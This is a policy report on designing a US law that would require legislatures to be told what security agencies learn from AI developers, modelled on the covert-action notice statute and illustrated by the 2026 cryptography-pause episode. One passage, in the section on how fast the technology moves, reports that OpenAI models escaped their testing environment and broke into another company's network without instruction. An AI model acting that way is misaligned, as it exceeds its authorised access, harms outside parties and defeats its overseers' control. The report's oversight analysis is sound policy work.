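# How to write a law requiring that legislatures be told what security agencies learn about AI progress

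## What security agencies are told about AI, and what Congress hears

In the United States, the companies that build the most advanced AI models tell national-security agencies things they do not tell the public. They may describe what an unreleased model can do, such as break into a computer network, or how fast their own research is going. They mostly do this by choice and in confidence. In this report, a "security-agency AI briefing" is any such disclosure, including access to the unreleased model itself. Congress oversees and funds the agencies but does not take part in these briefings, and legislators may learn of their contents months later or not at all.

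US law already requires the president to tell Congress about covert action, meaning government activity abroad in which the government hides its own role. Anyone drafting a similar law for AI would first need to know what information developers and security agencies exchange now, and how much of it reaches legislators.

The House and Senate each have an intelligence committee that oversees the US intelligence agencies, and these two committees do most of Congress's work on secret matters. Committee staff need a clearance, which the government grants if it decides, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with secrets up to a certain level. The agencies also have inspectors general, who audit and investigate their own agency and report to both its head and Congress.

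Suppose a developer confidentially tells the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and eavesdrops for the US government, that its AI agents have tripled the speed of its research. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks on its own. When AI systems speed up AI research by doing part of the work, this is called AI research acceleration. No secret operation has begun and no new model has gone on sale, but the speedup is relevant to almost any AI bill Congress might consider, because it changes how long a law would have to take effect before the technology moved on.

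### How the information reaches the agencies

The oldest current channel runs through the Commerce Department, whose National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, describes earlier agreements that gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI "prior to and following their public release". The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. CAISI has also reportedly been ordered to stop publishing. It is not an intelligence agency, and the intelligence committees do not usually oversee it, which complicates any law that would send all AI notices to those committees.

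President Trump opened a second channel on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. He gave a group of agencies led by the NSA until 1 August to develop a classified benchmark to test a model's ability to carry out cyber operations. A model that scores above the threshold is a covered frontier model. Its developer can then volunteer to give the government 30 days with it before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Trump also told the Treasury to lead a clearinghouse for information on AI-related vulnerabilities and a voluntary framework under which companies disclose their models. The NSA takes part in both, as does the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. One developer's account of one model could therefore end up in several departments, each with its own overseers in Congress.

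All of this depends on developers' willingness to take part. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers decline, if the agencies draw the criteria for covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. A more basic gap in the day 0 case is that the benchmark concerns cyber capability, which does not include a tripling of research speed. Even if the model behind the speed-up crossed the secret threshold for other reasons, the news about research speed would reach the NSA in a private conversation, outside the order's procedure.

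Three days after the order, on 5 June, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the national-security agencies to cooperate with companies so that agency staff can widely use the most capable models. It also directs the secretaries of defense and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director to help companies secure their data centres and AI technology, which can include information sharing, joint testing and joint research. The agencies will therefore learn some things without any disclosure. An analyst who works with a new model every day finds out what it can do without receiving a report, and engineers who test a system alongside its developers will learn a good deal about how those developers work.

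The Congressional Research Service's list of tasks under the order includes no report to Congress. The Service noted only that Congress may oversee the activities under the memorandum. Five weeks after the order, it also told members that the order itself did not define a covered frontier model, and that it was unclear how the agencies would pay for the new work.

Further promises followed on 29 September, when Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) described it as a set of voluntary standards with independent audits and protections against models accessing systems they should not enter. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, later cited the accord as the companies' commitment to act responsibly. Voluntary promises to the executive branch were being used where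 a statute might otherwise have applied.

### The cryptography episode of 2026

An episode in December 2026 showed how these channels work under strain. It concerned encryption, the mathematics that keeps bank transactions and private messages secret.

In the summer, at least three developers privately told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to unlock encryption, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), which Axios published on 6 December. They included Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google. The developers had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it, VandeHei reports, and the matter stayed secret for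 months.

The pauses seem to have come in stages. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report The Jerusalem Post ran as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google largely stopped its work in November, and one of the two sources said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei, however, says it is unclear whether every company complied.

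The public part took nine days:

- **30 November.** Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards built for the quantum era. Independent cryptographers judged it impractical, as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, recount.
- **2 December.** The NSA disclosed that leading AI companies had told it of "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some cryptographic systems in use, a phrase that PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) quotes. It told the operators of national-security systems to move at once to post-quantum encryption, which uses different mathematics so as to withstand quantum computers, according to Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*. Eight technology companies backed the call. On the same day the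 NSA issued a joint statement with CISA and the White House cyber office, in which the three saw no "immediate and widespread threat".
- **5 December.** Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said that the newer standards did not share these weaknesses and that there was no immediate threat.
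- **6 December.** Axios published VandeHei's account of the private talks.
- **7 December.** Reuters reported that the NSA was weighing tighter rules.
- **8 December.** The NSA denied that it was slowing AI.

The companies' statement confirms part of the Axios story. Raw Story's *Take this seriously* (2026) quotes its opening, which dates the discoveries to "recent months, while testing unreleased models". Caputo and colleagues report that the companies also acknowledged consulting the government on "what to disclose and when". Unnamed sources are therefore no longer the only evidence that developers told agencies first and that the two sides then decided together when to tell everyone else.

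The evidence for the request to pause is weaker. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, writes that the agency pushed back on reports that it had asked companies to pause research into encryption. But DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked them to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The NSA could truthfully deny slowing AI as a whole even if it had asked three companies to stop one line of work. Axios and Reuters both reported the request, citing unnamed sources, and the *New York Times* had reported on 3 December that OpenAI and Anthropic paused at the NSA's request. The NSA probably made some request, but its exact terms are unknown.

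VandeHei also claims, more broadly, that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He likens this to "a secret regulatory regime" and adds that it is not entirely clear why officials keep it secret. He does not mean this as an attack, and he calls the handling of the affair smart and proactive. There is a fair case for that view, since early publicity could have shown foreign code-breakers where to look. A law on notice to Congress would therefore need to inform legislators without making the finding public.

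Sharing AI findings with security agencies may soon be less voluntary. The NSA is weighing new rules, according to The Jerusalem Post, including one that would give the agency a first look at any significant finding in AI-backed code-breaking and another that would require clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast interview that how such work proceeds and "who sees what when" was for the government to decide. He presumably meant the executive branch, but a notice statute would give Congress a say as well.

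### Whether the intelligence committees knew

No public record appears to show whether or when the intelligence committees heard any of this before 2 December. VandeHei names the NSA, CAISI, Clayton's task force on "super intelligence" (the administration's preferred term for AI) and three companies, but does not mention Congress. Caputo and colleagues, who went through the week's announcements day by day, do not mention Congress either.

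This is weak evidence that nobody told them. Classified briefings leave few public traces, and members who attend one may not describe it. The committees' leaders could have known since July, or they could have read about it in the news.

On 17 November, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, the Republican who chairs the Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to Clayton to urge a national effort against AI-enabled cyber threats (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). They listed four recent developments: serious flaws that AI had uncovered in PHP, a programming language behind millions of websites; unauthorised AI agents inside bank customers' accounts; a run of data breaches in Japan; and a Chinese model that tried to connect to a server in China during a security test. They did not mention weaknesses in encryption, although,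 according to Reuters, Anthropic had been holding back its cryptography work since October. A senator who knew about the weaknesses could not have put them in a public letter, so the omission doesn't show whether Cantwell and Rounds knew.

Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Microsoft and Oracle received private briefings before joining the three developers in backing the NSA's call on 2 December, according to an Axios report excerpted in Political Wire's *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (2026). Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed the briefing: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." There were good reasons to tell companies that would have to replace the encryption, but the public cannot establish whether the Senate intelligence committee was also told in advance.

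### What senators had to ask for

Senators complained in writing about a related matter, so the record there is much better. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export-control power to order Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. It cited an undisclosed national-security concern, which officials later described as a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. The department and the company then negotiated in private for eighteen days. Trusted partners regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted all the controls on 30 June. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited public access to its newest model, GPT-5.6,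 after discussions with the administration.

That account comes from a letter that five Democratic senators sent on 3 August, which the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published. Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly objected to a "black-box" government process. They acknowledged that the administration might have had real security concerns, but complained that companies, customers and allies could not predict when access to an American model might disappear, and might turn to Chinese models instead. They also argued on constitutional grounds that when the executive uses power Congress has delegated, as it does in export control, it must "keep Congress fully apprised of its actions and procedures".

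The senators asked nine questions, including what standards the administration uses to decide that a model is a security risk, which legal powers it relies on, which officials decide, and how a company can contest the decision. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They sent the letter to the secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce and to three White House officials, but not to the NSA or the director of national intelligence, although one question was about the NSA's role.

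Warner's signature is the most telling of the five. The Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) notes that Warner is vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee. Warner therefore belongs to the Gang of Eight, which consists of the four party leaders in Congress and the senior member of each party on the two intelligence committees. Presidents may limit news of their most sensitive covert actions to this group. Yet Warner was publicly asking other departments which agencies judge AI models and by what rules. This is limited evidence that Warner had not been told, because opposition senators also write open letters to apply pressure, sometimes about things they already partly know. But the questions were about procedure, and the administration could have answered most of them without revealing any secret.

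The 30 days ran out in early September, and it is not clear whether the five senators received an answer. On 14 September a second member of the Gang of Eight, the Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, asked for a classified briefing for all senators, according to a FingerLakes1.com staff report, *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). Schumer wanted senior officials to explain how they test frontier models before deployment and how they assess severe risks. He said that the testing framework was still not public, which suggests that any full reply the five senators had received by then was not made public. He also asked about technology exports to China and about defending hospitals, power grids and election systems against AI-enabled attacks. The announcement gave no date for the briefing and named no officials who would attend, and it is unclear whether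 the briefing took place.

Letters of this kind have no legal force, and senators can only ask about what they already suspect. They could write within weeks about the suspension of two popular models because it was obvious to the public. A private message about research speed, like the one in the day-0 case, wouldn't take any model offline, so no senator would know to ask about it.

### How fast the technology moves

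How much a delay matters depends on how much changes in the meantime, and three developments of 2026 give some idea of that. According to the five senators, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation in July and broke into another company's network without being told to. In October AI uncovered flaws that had been in PHP for decades, and Cantwell and Rounds noted that organisations can take weeks or months to test and install a fix. No more than about half a year after first warning privately about code-breaking mathematics, the developers publicly confirmed weaknesses in encryption that the internet relies on. In an official judgement on 2 December, the NSA and its partners wrote of the "most significant and rapid technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution".

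These are signs of what models can do, but they do not measure how much AI research has accelerated, and VandeHei does not quantify how far the developers had exceeded their own expectations. The threefold speed-up in the day-0 case is an assumption. If research runs at *s* times its old speed, a delay of *d* days contains *s* × *d* days of research at the old pace. A legislator who still assumes the old pace will underestimate the progress by (*s* − 1) × *d* days. The table applies this, with *s* = 3, to intervals from 2026. The last row gives a range because "summer" could mean any date from late June to late September.

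| Interval | Calendar time | Research done, at the old pace | Part the legislator misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks over the Anthropic suspension, 12 to 30 June | 18 days | 54 days | 36 days |
| Pre-release access under Executive Order 14409 | 30 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Time allowed for developing the classified benchmark | 60 days | 180 days | 120 days |
| First private cryptography talks to the NSA's warning | 10 to 23 weeks | 30 to 69 weeks | 20 to 46 weeks |

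The figures are crude. They assume that research speed stays constant after day 0. If faster research produces better agents that speed it up again, the table understates the gap. The table could also overstate the gap, because discoveries tend to get harder as the easy ones run out, so three times the research may not yield three times the progress. But even if only half of the extra research turned into progress, a secret that lasted as long as the cryptography talks would leave Congress behind by ten to 23 weeks more than the time that had passed.

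## How the covert-action law works, and whether it already covers AI briefings

Existing law probably doesn't require the NSA to pass on to Congress a message like the developer's day-0 news that its research has tripled in speed, so a new statute may be needed. The covert-action law does not cover that message. A wider duty to keep the intelligence committees informed of "intelligence activities" might cover it, but the law barely defines the term, and the agencies decide for themselves what to report.

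The covert-action law is still the obvious model for a drafter because it sets out in some detail who must tell whom about a secret, when, and in what form.

### How Congress built the law

The Congressional Research Service (2008) traces the rules to 1974, when revelations about secret military operations in Southeast Asia led Congress to pass the Hughes-Ryan Amendment. The amendment let the CIA pay for a covert action only if the president found it important to national security and described it to the appropriate committees "in a timely fashion", a phrase Congress did not define.

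In 1980 President Carter ordered an attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran without telling the committees first. Most members accepted the need for secrecy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*. But Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, suggested that a president who feared leaks could tell a smaller group, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". Congress then let presidents tell only the Gang of Eight about the most sensitive covert actions.

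Congress created the present structure in 1991, after the Iran-Contra affair. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1991 for the Intelligence Activities* (1991) explains that the older rules were in two laws that did not match, and that the 1974 rule on presidential approval applied only to the CIA. Congress replaced them with three sections that apply across the government, now sections 3091, 3092 and 3093 of title 50 of the U.S. Code. In 2010 it required more of the notices to be in writing and added a review every 180 days for secrets that the president has shared with only eight members of Congress.

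### From the president's decision to the notice

Section 3093 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, applies when the government plans a covert action. This means an activity of the US government that is meant "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad" and in which the government intends to hide its own role. Congress excluded several kinds of work, including activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence, traditional counterintelligence (protection against foreign spies), and traditional diplomacy, military action and law enforcement.

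Secrecy alone doesn't make an operation a covert action. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991* (1991), in which House and Senate negotiators explained the text they had settled on, states that the definition does not apply if the government openly admits that an operation is its own but hides its purpose.

The day-0 message fails this first test because the NSA has received some information and has not tried to influence anything abroad. At most, it is acquiring information, which Congress excluded from the definition of covert action. The 1974 law excluded only activities whose sole purpose was to collect intelligence, but the Senate committee later changed "sole" to "primary" because neither the CIA nor Congress had ever really applied the stricter test. So even if the NSA's talks with a developer had some incidental effect abroad, they would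 not become a covert action.

An official could stop there. But to see how the rest of the law would work for AI, suppose Congress had added AI briefings to the definition.

**The finding.** The president would have to sign a finding, a written determination that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign-policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency the president may decide orally, but someone must record the decision at the time and write it up as a finding within 48 hours. A finding cannot approve anything that has already happened or authorise a breach of the Constitution or a statute. It must name each agency that will pay for the action or take a significant part in it, and disclose whether the president expects to use outsiders, such as a company or a foreign government.

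Little of this fits the day-0 case. The president has not decided to receive the developer's message and may not know it exists. The message doesn't support a foreign-policy objective, and the NSA would already have received it before anyone could draft a finding.

The list of agencies would be useful, though, since several departments may hold parts of the same developer's account. Under the rule on outsiders, a finding need only disclose that the president contemplates using an outside party and does not have to identify it, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. A drafter who copied this rule word for word would let the NSA leave out the developer's name.

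**Notice before the action starts.** The president must report the finding in writing to both intelligence committees as soon as possible after approving it and before the action begins, and must give each chair a signed copy. The committees cannot veto the action. The Senate committee wrote that the main purpose of early notice is to let the committees advise the president, since their private discussion must replace the public debate that usually comes before a major step in foreign policy.

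With an AI briefing, Congress can't give advice before the speedup begins, because the developer's research had already sped up before day 0. Its advice could still affect later decisions, such as whether the government asks the developer to slow down.

**The Gang of Eight exception.** If the president decides that "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" make it essential, the finding may go only to the eight leaders and any other congressional leaders the president chooses to add. The president must give a written statement of reasons. Within 180 days the president must either open the finding to every member of the two committees or send the eight a new statement that the limit is still essential. The same choice returns 180 days after each new statement, and nothing caps the number of renewals. (The Congressional Research Service describes the renewal statement as going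 to all committee members, but the statute sends it only to the eight.)

The president must tell the other committee members that a finding has gone to the eight and give them a general description of it, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. The president must also record which members of Congress received the finding and on what date. A similar record for AI briefings would show whether the committees heard anything before the public did, a question the cryptography episode left open.

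The 180-day period is too long for AI. A developer working at three times its old speed does 540 days' worth of research in that time. The general description is also harder to write for AI than for a covert action. An official can outline a covert action by naming a region and a broad aim without saying how it works. The day-0 secret is little more than the fact that a leading developer's research has become much faster, so once an official tells a committee that, only the developer's name and the exact speedup are left to protect.

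**Late notice.** The president may also start a covert action without telling anyone in Congress, but must then "fully inform" the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why they weren't told beforehand.

The statute is slightly unclear about who must receive this late notice. The Congressional Research Service concluded that it must go to the full committees, because a president who does not tell the eight in advance loses the option of telling only them afterwards. But the Senate committee's 1991 report describes that option as also available after the operation has started. The statute's wording favours the first reading, but anyone borrowing it should state who must receive late notice.

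The bigger dispute is over the word "timely". *The President's Compliance with the "Timely Notification" Requirement* (U.S. Department of Justice, 1986) argued that the president has wide discretion and may wait until disclosure would no longer threaten the operation's success. The department's lawyers admitted in a footnote that they had worked under urgent time pressure and had not analysed every argument on both sides. Both intelligence committees rejected the opinion. President George H. W. Bush later told them that he expected to give late notice "within a few days", and would wait longer only by relying on his constitutional powers. The 1991 negotiators adopted "a few days" as the right reading, but conceded that no statute could take away a power the Constitution gives the president.

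Under Bush's reading, Congress would learn of the tripling in the first week, but the Justice Department's reading would let the NSA withhold the news for as long as the developer's lead needed protection, possibly until the lead ended.

A president might raise the same constitutional objection to a law on AI briefings, but it would probably be weaker. The Justice Department based its argument on the president's authority over foreign affairs, which it contrasted with the president's more limited inherent powers at home. An American company's account of its own research is largely a domestic matter. However, the department also quoted a Supreme Court passage on the president's need for confidential sources, and the Senate committee accepted that laws restricting how the president gathers information raise more constitutional difficulties than laws regulating covert action. A duty to share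 information doesn't restrict how it is gathered, though developers might tell the NSA less if they knew that Congress would be told. No such law exists, so no court has ruled on the question.

**Significant changes.** Once a covert action is under way, the president must report any significant change or major new step in the same manner as the original finding. In judging whether a new step is significant, the president must consider six things:

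- a significant risk of loss of life;
- an expansion of existing authorities, including those for research and development;
- significant spending;
- whether the law on intelligence funding separately requires notice;
- a significant risk of exposing intelligence sources or methods;
- a foreseeable risk of serious diplomatic damage if the activity leaked.

A duty to update would suit AI well. If the developer told the NSA on day 40 that its research was now running at six times the old speed, an earlier notice that the speed had tripled would be badly out of date. But none of the six factors measures technical progress, so a drafter would need to write new ones.

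### The wider duty to keep the committees informed

The covert-action rules are a special case within a broader scheme. Under section 3091, as Congress enacted it in 1991, the president must keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of US intelligence activities, including significant anticipated ones. The president must also promptly report illegal intelligence activity. Each committee must in turn alert its chamber, or the relevant committees within it, to intelligence matters that need attention. For instance, if the House intelligence committee learned about the tripling, it might have to alert the committee drafting an AI bill, while following the House's rules for protecting secrets.

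Section 3092 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, puts a similar duty on the director of national intelligence and on the head of every department or agency "involved in intelligence activities". The duty covers activities they are responsible for, carry out, or have others carry out on their behalf. For a significant anticipated activity or a significant failure, they must send a written report with the relevant facts and an explanation of why it matters. Agency heads must also hand over any information about intelligence activities that either committee requests for its work. The committees' power to request information is broad but, like the senators' letters, it depends on their knowing what to ask for.

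Officials must carry out these duties only as far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting classified information about sensitive intelligence sources and methods, or "other exceptionally sensitive matters". The Senate committee meant this narrowly, and its examples of exceptionally sensitive matters were the operational details of military deployments and extraordinarily sensitive diplomatic contacts. Congress also barred officials from withholding information on the ground that telling the committees is itself an unauthorised disclosure, although the Senate committee added that this rule was not meant to cancel the "due regard" clause.

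In the day-0 case, the NSA might call the developer a sensitive source. It might also cite its promises of confidentiality, since early access under Executive Order 14409 comes with confidentiality and security conditions (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). But the clause protects classified information, and a company's wish to keep a trade secret private doesn't make it classified. The NSA could classify the message and then rely on the clause, but it would still have difficulty showing that protecting the source required withholding the speed-up itself, because it could report the tripling without naming the developer.

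The audience for secrets other than covert actions can also be narrowed informally. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) describes a custom of briefing only the chair and the senior opposition member of each committee. No statute provides for this, but the committees have reportedly accepted it.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's directive *Congressional Notification*, revised in 2017, makes the head of each intelligence agency responsible for deciding which events to report. It calls for written notice within 14 days of the agency head's final decision that a significant activity is reportable. It sets no deadline for that decision, so if the NSA's director took 30 days to decide that the day-0 message was reportable, the written notice could arrive on day 44 and still be on time.

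### Whether a briefing is an "intelligence activity"

Everything now turns on two words that Congress left almost undefined. The 1991 Act specifies only that "intelligence activities" include covert actions.

The argument that the law already covers AI briefings starts with the NSA. The 1991 Act lists the NSA among the bodies whose "intelligence activities" it funds, and section 3092 covers all of an agency's intelligence activities, at home or abroad. Learning confidential facts about a technology with military uses is close to an intelligence agency's ordinary work.

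The NSA also has an active role under Executive Order 14409, because its director decides which models count as covered frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's classified assessment and may never learn the result. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls putting an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial AI "a significant institutional choice". The Senate committee wrote in 1991 that agencies should tell it about "important new program initiatives", and a standing programme to assess the country's most capable AI models sounds like one.

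The directive also supports this side. It sets a presumption in favour of written notice and tells agencies to notify when unsure. It asks them to report substantial changes in the capabilities or known vulnerabilities of intelligence systems, and developments that affect intelligence programmes and have a substantial impact on national security. The summer's private warnings about encryption fit that description well, because the NSA's work depends on which codes are safe. The day-0 message fits less well, but a tripling of research speed would affect how soon the NSA's tools, and its targets' defences, go out of date.

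Section 3092 requires notice of activities, and the case against coverage is that what an agency knows is not an activity. The NSA could report the activity by telling the committees that it holds regular talks with AI developers, without repeating what a developer said on day 0. A committee that wanted to know what was said would have to ask.

Information about AI progress may also not count as intelligence. A separate part of the 1991 Act, on the use of commercial cover by military intelligence, defines intelligence collection as the collection of foreign intelligence and counterintelligence information. An American company's research speed appears to be neither. That definition does not govern section 3092, but it suggests what legislators had in mind. The NSA also protects national-security computer systems, and it could say that assessing whether a model is a dangerous hacking tool is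 part of that job and not an intelligence activity.

The directive's exception for "routine informational briefings" probably does not exclude a developer's briefing to an agency. The phrase appears in a list of ways in which agencies report to Congress, so it most naturally means briefings that agencies give to the committees, rather than briefings they receive.

The NSA's programme of assessing models probably is an intelligence activity, or is close enough that the directive's rule for doubtful cases favours notice. The NSA probably does not have to volunteer the contents of the day-0 message. The law gives a director plenty of support for telling the committees, but also a respectable excuse for not doing so. Neither the statute nor the directive deals with information that a private company volunteers about its own research, and the 1991 reports do not settle the question.

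### When the NSA does more than listen

The answer changes if the NSA acts on what it has heard. Suppose that on day 10 it asks the developer to pause the research.

This request is arguably a covert action. Intelligence officials reportedly sought the 2026 cryptography pauses partly because they feared that China could steal the work. A secret request with that motive is an attempt to affect what a foreign power can do, and the public does not see the government's role. But the immediate effect is on a laboratory in the United States, and it is a stretch to say that preventing a theft influences "conditions abroad". Protecting against espionage is also the purpose of traditional counterintelligence, which Congress excluded from the definition. The Senate committee took "traditional" to mean customary practice and did not require an exact precedent for every technique. It is still unclear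 whether asking a company to stop its own research is customary.

The history of the 1991 law also suggests that a request to pause is not in itself a covert action. In 1990, both chambers passed a first version that would have treated asking a foreign government or private citizen to carry out a covert action as a covert action in its own right. Bush refused to sign it, mainly because he thought the vague wording could inhibit diplomats, and Congress took that sentence out. Even under the first version, a request to pause would have counted only if the pause itself were a covert action.

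But if the NSA argues that the request is counterintelligence, it very likely concedes that the request is an intelligence activity, to which section 3092 applies. The 1991 negotiators mentioned counterintelligence activities that the Defense Department had already reported to the committees, so they evidently regarded such work as reportable. The directive also requires agencies to give written notice of significant activities they undertake at the specific direction of the president or the National Security Council. The existing law therefore covers a request to pause better than it covers the news that prompted it. If the motive was only to give companies time to replace weak encryption, the NSA could again call the request cybersecurity, which would leave it unclear whether section 3092 applies.

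The NSA would need authority from outside the order to make a pause compulsory. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* quotes a clause in the order that disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing" or preclearance. The directive requires an agency's general counsel to tell the committees about any significant legal interpretation that affects the agency's intelligence activities, within 30 days of the start of an activity that relies on it.

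Using the developer's model in operations is an easier case. Using it to break into foreign networks and collect information would plainly be an intelligence activity, and the directive requires written notice of new collection techniques that depart significantly from earlier ones. If the NSA used the model to sabotage a foreign network and hid the American role, the operation would normally need a finding. If the same sabotage were part of a military campaign under a military commander, it could count as a traditional military activity, and the armed services and appropriations committees would oversee it instead. In each case, however, the notice would be about the operation, so the committees might learn that the NSA had a powerful new tool without learning that the developer's research had tripled in speed.

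Existing law is weakest if the developer briefs CAISI instead. The directive covers only the intelligence agencies, including those inside the Defense Department, as a U.S. House of Representatives committee has noted, so it does not bind the Commerce Department. Section 3092 is somewhat wider because it binds the head of any department involved in intelligence activities. If CAISI tested a model at the NSA's request, the work might count as an intelligence activity carried out on the NSA's behalf. But if CAISI tested the model only as part of its own job, section 3092 would not require the secretary of commerce to tell anyone in Congress.

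If CAISI passed the news on to the NSA, the committees might learn of the sharing arrangement under a different rule. Section 3313 of the U.S. Code, in its 2017 wording, requires intelligence agencies to send the committees their agreements with other parts of the US government on significant operational activities or policy. A standing agreement between the NSA and CAISI to share AI findings could qualify. Because that wording covers only agreements with other government bodies, the NSA would not have to send the committees an agreement with a company under this rule.

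### What carries over to AI briefings

The table sorts the main provisions by how well they fit a briefing like the one on day 0. Those in the last five rows assume the president has decided to do something.

| Provision | Fit with an AI briefing |
|---|---|
| Written notice to both intelligence committees, with the facts and why they matter | Carries over |
| List of the agencies involved | Carries over, as a list of the agencies that hold the information |
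| Disclosure that outsiders are involved | Carries over, but a drafter must decide whether to require the developer's name |
| Written reasons for telling only a few leaders, with regular renewal | Carries over, but 180 days is too long |
| General description for other committee members | Carries over in part, because the secret may be a single fact |
| Record of which members of Congress learned what, and when | Carries over |
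| Notice of significant changes | Carries over, with new measures of what is significant |
| Protection for sources and methods | Carries over, but needs a separate rule for trade secrets |
| A finding signed by the president | Assumes a presidential decision |
| A foreign-policy objective | Assumes that the president wants to achieve something abroad |
| Notice before the action starts | Assumes a planned action, so it fits a request to pause but not a briefing |
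| Ban on approving past actions | Assumes that the president has something to approve |
| Late notice "in a timely fashion" | Assumes that the president chose to act first and tell Congress later |

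## Defining what must be reported

A notice law needs a trigger, the event that starts the duty to notify. In the covert-action law, the trigger is the president's decision to act, but on day 0 nobody in government has decided anything. The drafter has to pick a different event and define it so that officials can't easily miss it or argue that it never happened.

### Deeks's proposal

The closest existing proposal comes from Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former deputy legal adviser at the National Security Council. Deeks (2023), in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, argued that Congress should use the covert-action law as a model for governing the riskiest AI tools that security agencies themselves use. Deeks put four kinds of tool in that group:

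- tools that could start an armed conflict, or the use of nuclear weapons, on their own;
- tools that could start using physical force on their own;
- tools that lead directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people;
- tools that might cause dangerous international tension if an adversary discovered them.

The statute would apply to any tool that poses a significant risk of loss of life. It would also apply if a leak about the tool carried a reasonably foreseeable risk of serious damage to US diplomatic or military relations. The covert-action law already uses similar factors to decide whether a change to an operation is significant.

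The president would have to sign an "AI determination" before authorising such a tool. In it, the president would briefly describe the tool, name the agencies that may use it, and determine that using it is necessary to promote national security. The president would also have to assess that the use would not violate the Constitution or US law, and conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks. The president would then notify certain committees within a short period and keep them informed of significant failures and changes in use. Deeks also suggested that Congress consider banning high-risk AI that is likely to influence American politics or public opinion, such as a deepfake that might spread in the United States.

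If presidential approval proved too slow or burdensome, Cabinet-level officials could sign the determinations for tools their own agencies use and send them to the committees that oversee those agencies. Deeks added that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies might need separate statutes because they have different missions and overseers. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced as S. 4656 on 2 June, would allow approval at a lower level. An under secretary of defense, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or someone more senior would approve high-consequence military AI in writing, and the department would notify the armed services committees before first using each category of it.

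For the day-0 case, who signs the determination matters less than the requirement that the government be about to use an AI tool. The agents belong to the developer, and the government is not using them. If the NSA later adopted them for a high-risk operation, the determination would describe the tool but would not have to mention what it had done for the developer's research. Deeks's fallback, in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, suits AI briefings better. If Congress can't agree on a framework statute, Deeks would have it pass a plain duty to report on national-security AI, like the existing duties to report on offensive cyber operations or foreign-intelligence surveillance. Deeks was still writing about the government's own use of AI, but a plain reporting duty doesn't need a presidential decision to trigger it.

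### Patel's objection

Faiza Patel, who co-directs the Brennan Center's programme on liberty and national security, identified a problem with notice laws when reviewing Deeks's later book. Such laws "presume a discrete set of identifiable actions" (Patel, 2025, *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*). A covert operation begins on a particular date, but an AI system that supports battlefield command may run continuously and produce a stream of outputs, none of which stands out as the point at which to notify Congress. Patel concluded that Congress will have to set criteria for which AI-assisted decisions or incidents it wants to hear about.

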